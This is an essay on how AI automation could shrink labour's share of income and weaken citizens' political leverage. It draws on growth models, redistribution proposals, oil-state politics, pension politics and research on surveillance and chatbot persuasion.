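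The history of conscription partly tests the claim that rights depend on usefulness. Britain gave nearly all men the vote in 1918, when millions of them were serving in the military, and the United States lowered its voting age from 21 to 18 in 1971, when it was drafting teenagers for Vietnam. Britain stopped conscripting men in 1960 and the United States in 1973, but neither took anyone's vote away as a result. A right can apparently outlast the need that helped people win it. However, both governments still needed these people as workers and taxpayers, and AI could end all of those needs within a generation.

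### What happens to pay

Workers' share of income can collapse while their pay rises. Suppose an economy's output is (0.5√K + 0.5√L)², where K is capital, such as machines and computers, and L is labour, which stays at 1. The wage is the extra output per unit of added labour, which here is 0.5 × (0.5√K + 0.5√L) ÷ √L.

When K is 1, output is 1 and the wage is 0.5, so workers get half of all income. When K grows to 100, output rises to (5 + 0.5)², or 30.25, and the wage rises to 2.75. Workers can buy five and a half times as much as before, although their share of income has fallen to 9 percent.

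In this economy, machines compete with people but cannot do everything people do. If engineers invent a robot that can do any job, an employer will not pay a worker more than it costs to rent the robot. The wage then depends on how much capital a robot takes to build.

| | Start (K = 1) | K = 100, no robot | K = 100, robot takes 5 units of capital | K = 100, robot takes 1 unit of capital |
|---|---|---|---|---|
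| Output | 1 | 30.25 | 31.5 | 50.5 |
| Yearly rent on a unit of capital | 0.5 | 0.275 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Wage | 0.5 | 2.75 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| Labour's share of income | 50% | 9% | 5% | 1% |

With the expensive robot, five units of capital rent for 0.3 each, so the wage cannot stay above 1.5. With the cheap robot, the wage falls back to 0.5, even though the economy is 50 times as large as at the start. Further growth would not raise the wage in either case. If capital rose to 10,000, the wage would still be 1.5 with the expensive robot and 0.5 with the cheap one, compared with 25.25 in the economy without robots.

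*We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) proves a general version of this result. It assumes that computers can in principle do all work, including physical jobs by controlling machines, and that computing power keeps growing. Wages then settle at or below the value of the computing power needed to replace each worker, and labour's share of income falls towards zero. Restrepo still expects wages to be higher on average than before such AI arrived. The outcome could be worse in the worked example, where the wage would fall to about 0.31 if one unit of capital could do the work of four people.

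Labour's share of income might take a long time to reach zero. Restrepo puts a human brain at 10^16 to 10^18 calculations a second and all the world's computers at 10^21. By those estimates, computing power would have to grow between 80,000-fold and 8 million-fold to match eight billion brains, which would take 16 to 23 years if it doubled every year. Under his formula, workers could still receive up to half of all income at that point, and the limit is higher before then.

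### The argument over *Capital in the 22nd Century*

In their December 2025 essay *Capital in the 22nd Century*, Trammell and Patel consider who would own the machines. Thomas Piketty had argued that inequality tends to grow without limit because the rich save more than the poor and earn higher returns. Trammell and Patel write in their subtitle that he was wrong about the past and is probably right about the future.

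They think he was wrong about the past because machines used to need people. A third hammer is not much use to someone with two hands, so when the rich bought more machines, the return on each one fell and wages rose. If output is instead 2KL ÷ (K + L), extra machines add little without extra workers. Raising K from 1 to 100 then raises output only from 1 to 1.98, but labour's share rises from 50 to 99 percent. A larger share doesn't always mean a higher wage, though. Workers earn 1.96 here, compared with 2.75 under the earlier formula, where they received 9 percent of a much larger output.

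Once machines can work without people, this correction stops. Most Americans have little capital. The Gini coefficient for American incomes before redistribution is 0.42, but it is 0.75 for wealth and more than 0.9 for publicly traded shares. The poorer half of Americans hold about half their wealth in property, mostly their own homes, which are of little use for making chips or robots. If nearly all income came from capital, Trammell and Patel think the Gini coefficient for income could reach about 0.95. The highest any country has recorded is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014.

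Poor countries would also lose their usual way of catching up. Bangladesh grew by combining imported machines with cheap labour, but that labour would be worth little if robots were cheaper.

Albrecht (2026), in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, separates the essay's claim that labour's share of income will go to zero from its claim that a global, progressive tax on capital would then be essentially the only way to prevent extreme inequality. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Dos Capital*, complains more generally that people who argue about the economics of AI often don't state their key assumptions.

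One such assumption is that people will not care who does the work. Trammell concedes in a follow-up, Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?*, that the argument for a vanishing labour share is "too quick", because a concert, for example, partly consists of people performing. Restrepo doubts that this protects much work, and asks whether anyone would keep a sick child from a far better AI doctor just to have a human one.

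Even a modest preference for work done by people could raise pay a lot. In the economy with the cheap robot, the machines' owners receive about 50. If they spent a tenth of that on concerts, nursing and other work they wanted people to do, they would pay workers about 5 in total, ten times the wage of 0.5. But these workers would have much less bargaining power than dockworkers. A strike by musicians, for example, would not stop the supply of food or electricity.

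### Taxes and shares in the models of 2026

Economists have begun to work out which policies would spread the gains from AI, and the answer depends on how much work AI can do. Jackson and Kanik (2026), in *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI*, model an economy where AI replaces only some workers. In their model, workers whom AI can replace, such as customer service staff, earn less as it improves. Nurses' and teachers' earnings rise in line with total output, and those of the engineers who build AI rise faster. Because output grows, the government can tax the engineers, compensate the workers AI replaces, and leave everyone better off than before.

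How high the tax has to be depends on the goal. Keeping the replaced workers at their old standard of living requires a tax on engineers that rises at first and later falls, because the engineers' incomes grow so much. If the goal is to give all workers an equal share of the gains, the tax has to keep rising. If one company controls AI, its profits are at first too small to pay for the compensation, but later a tax on them is enough by itself.

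*Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) compares policies under partial and full automation. Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka expect AI software to earn a shrinking share of income in the long run, because anyone with enough chips can run more copies of it. People keep a substantial share of income if they remain essential to some tasks. Under full automation, income goes to the owners of the computers, robots and other equipment that run the software.

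| Policy | Some tasks still need people | AI can do every essential task |
|---|---|---|
| Tax on capital, paid out equally | Reduces inequality | Reduces inequality, more so at higher rates |
| Equal shares in capital that nobody can sell | Reduces inequality | Largely determines how equal incomes are |
| Tax on AI services | Helps at first, then raises little | Helps at first, then raises little |
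| Basic income | Depends on who pays for it | Depends on who pays for it |

In their view, shares might last longer than a tax because capital owners would have less opportunity to hide profits or lobby for smaller payments. People would have to be barred from selling their shares, or ownership would soon become concentrated again.

Governments would need new sources of revenue even if they paid nobody a basic income. *Position* (Irwin, Wu and Barez, 2026) quotes a formula by the economists Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood for the most a government can raise by taxing work. As a share of national output, this maximum is s ÷ (1 + εs), where s is labour's share of income and ε measures how much taxable work shrinks when the tax rises. If ε is 1, a government can raise up to 37.5 percent of output when labour's share is 60 percent, but only 8 percent when labour's share is 9 percent.

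Irwin and colleagues favour a tax on tokens, charged in the country where people use the AI. This would help the Philippines, which cannot easily tax an American company's profits but can tax what Filipinos buy from it. Growiec and colleagues think the tax's revenue would eventually shrink as a share of the economy, so the two groups disagree more about later decades than about the next one.

None of these taxes would necessarily save jobs. *The AI Layoff Trap* (2026) shows why. If a firm keeps 70 percent of its profits after tax, the choices that maximize its profits before tax also maximize what it keeps. A tax on profits therefore pays for benefits without changing how much firms automate. A charge on each automated task would reduce automation.

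On paper, the redistribution would take only a small tax. In the cheap-robot economy, a 10 percent tax on capital income would raise about 5. Giving that to workers would bring their income, including wages, to 5.5, twice what they earned in the economy without robots.

Collecting the tax would be harder. Trammell and Patel consider an investor with equal amounts of capital in two countries, one of which raises its tax. If she earns 5 percent a year and puts all her new investment in the other country, it takes about a decade before she has twice as much there as in the country that raised its tax. If fast growth raises her return to 100 percent, it takes less than a year. A robot factory also doesn't need a skilled local workforce, so it could be built almost anywhere. Trammell and Patel conclude that countries would have to agree on a tax, and that the country attracting the most capital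 might become too powerful for the others to punish.

### What oil money did to governments

Oil states are the closest existing test of how a government treats people whose taxes it does not need. Political scientists call a country that lives on oil revenue or similar income a rentier state. The claim that such a state will serve its citizens worse is known as the resource curse.

Michael Ross gave influential evidence for a political resource curse in *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001). He compared 113 countries between 1971 and 1997 and found that those relying more on oil exports tended to be less democratic, even after he accounted for income and other differences. He suggested that oil money lets governments keep taxes low, buy support and pay for repression.

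Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo disputed this in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011). Many oil states might have been dictatorships even without oil, so comparing them with countries like Denmark does little to show that oil was the cause. They instead followed countries over time, some as far back as 1800, and compared each one before and after it came to rely on oil or minerals. They found no general tendency for resources to make countries less democratic.

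Jørgen Juel Andersen and Ross replied in *The Big Oil Change* (2014) that the effect appears only from about 1980. Until the 1970s, foreign companies kept much of the profit. Then many governments took over their oil industries and began to collect the money themselves. This explanation is plausible and fits both results, but choosing a turning point after seeing the data makes a finding less secure.

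If Andersen and Ross are right, the key question is who receives the money. AI companies currently keep most of what they make. According to Drago and Laine, taxes on companies supplied only 11.5 percent of government revenue in the average rich country in 2022, while oil supplies about 30 percent in Norway and 75 percent in Saudi Arabia. They suggest watching for rich countries' budgets to start resembling those of oil states. Large taxes on AI profits would cause that change, so the policy that best protects people's incomes could also make their government less dependent on them.

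Oil states differ widely in how they treat their people. Drago and Laine quote Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog's comparison of Oman and Equatorial Guinea. Each country earned a little over $8,000 per person a year from natural resources between 1995 and 2014. Both were desperately poor in the 1970s, and each then spent decades under a single autocrat. By 2010 Oman had cut child deaths from 159 to 9 per thousand births, while Equatorial Guinea, where the president's circle kept most of the money, had cut them only from 263 to 109.

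Eibl and Hertog think rulers such as Oman's built welfare states because they faced a credible threat of revolt. British elites may have extended the vote for a similar reason. This is discouraging if AI can do most work, because a ruler with automated police would have less reason to fear a revolt.

Institutions built before oil is discovered seem to matter a great deal. Drago and Laine cite a 2019 study by Masi and Ricciuti, who found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but that those already fairly democratic did not. Norway and Alaska, which had elections and working courts before their oil money, fit this pattern.

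That is good news for countries that are democracies now, but even Norway is an incomplete test. Most Norwegian adults have jobs and pay income tax, so their government still needs them. Kuwait is a closer test because its citizens pay no income tax, many of them work for the state, and foreigners do most of the private sector's work. Kuwaitis had elected a parliament with real powers since the 1960s, but in May 2024 the emir dissolved it and suspended parts of the constitution for up to four years. Kuwaitis kept their public jobs and subsidies but lost their main way of influencing the government.

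### Votes without jobs

People who don't work can have a great deal of political power. About three-quarters of Americans over 65 vote in presidential elections, compared with about half of those under 25. In 2005, just after winning re-election, President George W. Bush proposed moving part of Social Security, the public pension, into private accounts. His party controlled both houses of Congress, but neither house voted on the plan.

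In 1980 the British government stopped raising the basic state pension in line with earnings and linked it to prices instead. Over the next three decades the pension kept its purchasing power but fell from about a quarter of average earnings to about a sixth. Since 2011 governments have generally followed the "triple lock", which raises the pension each year by the highest of inflation, earnings growth or 2.5 percent. Pensioners could vote throughout, so their votes protected their living standards better than their share of the country's income.

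American children, who neither work nor vote, have done worse than pensioners. Congress temporarily increased payments to families in 2021 but let the increase expire, and child poverty, counting taxes and benefits, rose from 5.2 percent that year to 12.4 percent in 2022. Parents can vote with their children's interests in mind, but they have not defended these payments as effectively as pensioners have defended theirs.

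The comparison suggests that people without jobs can keep an income if they vote and feel entitled to it. The political scientist Andrea Louise Campbell argues in *How Policies Make Citizens* (2003) that Social Security made older Americans more politically active by giving them more money and something to defend. Payments from AI profits might do the same for their recipients, which is a reason to start them while they are still small.

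Workers have a personal reason to support the pensions they pay for, because they have elderly parents and expect to grow old themselves. Jobless people in an automated economy would lack this advantage, since the owners of AI companies would not expect to need a basic income. But a jobless majority would have far more votes than pensioners do, and would be asking for money from a small group of owners rather than from their own neighbours.

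Trammell and Patel think redistribution could even become easier. Governments hesitate to tax high earners partly because they want people to work hard and start businesses, and this matters less when machines do the work. Voters also tend to think inherited wealth is less deserved than wages. But they say the argument applies only "as long as democracy lasts".

### Surveillance, police and persuasion

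An election gives people power only if they can organise, find out what is happening and make a losing government leave. In the past, rulers needed many people's help to stop any of this. In 1937 Michigan's governor refused to use troops to evict the Flint strikers, and soldiers and police officers in many countries have refused to fire on crowds. Kulveit and colleagues worry that automated forces would not refuse, and that a government with good enough surveillance could stop a protest before it began.

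*AI-tocracy* (2023), by Martin Beraja and colleagues, found that Chinese local governments, which do not have to win elections, bought more facial-recognition technology after episodes of unrest. Places that had bought more of it then had less unrest than expected given local conditions. This technology would be less dangerous where courts could limit its use and newspapers could report abuses, though a government intent on staying in power would try to weaken both first.

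AI can also change how people vote. In *Persuading Voters Using Human–AI Dialogues* (2025), Hause Lin and colleagues tested chatbots that argued for a candidate. During the 2024 American campaign, a conversation with a chatbot supporting Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters about 4 points towards her on a 100-point scale. In Canada and Poland, the effect on opposition voters was about 10 points. The participants had agreed to talk to a chatbot, and many people in a real campaign would not. Rival parties can both use the technology, so the danger is greatest if one side controls the chatbots most people rely on.

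Trammell and Patel suggest that ordinary people might keep some power because AI could make it easier for them to cause damage, for example with an engineered virus. They compare deliberately keeping power widely spread to going to the gym after physical work has disappeared. Nobody has yet designed a form of this power that is safe to distribute widely. It also seems a poor substitute for a strike, because a virus would keep spreading even after its target agreed to terms. Fear of such attacks would also give governments a popular reason to expand surveillance.

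For these reasons, votes and courts may protect people less than the pensioners' record suggests. They work best where people still staff the army, the police and the civil service, so a democracy has good reason to keep people in those jobs even when machines could do them more cheaply. Kulveit and colleagues would answer that competition with other countries makes this hard to sustain. That competition is a serious problem for armies, but much less so for judges, election officials and local police.

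### Competition, and owning the machines early

Competition among AI companies might spread the gains without government help. Competition brought down the price of HIV drugs, and it is bringing down the price of AI. Jackson and Kanik find that a monopoly slows the spread of AI and leaves less to share. But people benefit from low prices only if they have money to spend. The worked example already assumes perfect competition, and workers in the economy with the cheap robot still receive 1 percent of income.

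Cheap AI would not make everything else cheap. Kulveit and colleagues point out that machines need land, energy and raw materials, so medical advice could become almost free while rent and electricity became harder to afford. Competition among AI companies does protect people in another way, because a government that depends on ten companies for revenue is harder to capture than one that depends on a single company. Competition therefore seems more useful as a check on the companies' power than as a way to pay people.

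Shared ownership addresses income more directly. In the economy with the cheap robot, the wage is 2.25 lower than in the economy without robots, and each unit of capital earns 0.5. Workers would therefore need to own only 4.5 of the 100 units of capital to make up the difference. If they kept the same share as capital grew, their income would grow with the economy, whereas their wages alone would not.

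Owning shares does not guarantee political power, however. Shareholders depend on a government to enforce their claims. Small, scattered owners also have trouble acting together, and if a fund votes on their behalf, whoever runs it gains much of their influence. Surveillance and automated police would make it easier for a future government to take the shares back. But confiscating property from millions of people would probably meet more resistance than reducing a benefit.

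Timing could matter more than the exact size of the stake. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues that agreements to share power may be possible only before AI begins to accelerate research dramatically. One reason is that nobody yet knows which companies or countries will come out ahead, so each can gain by insuring itself against losing. Ordinary people also have more to bargain with now, because they can still strike and governments still rely largely on taxes from their work. If they wait until machines do nearly all work, they will have to win the same shares with their votes alone.
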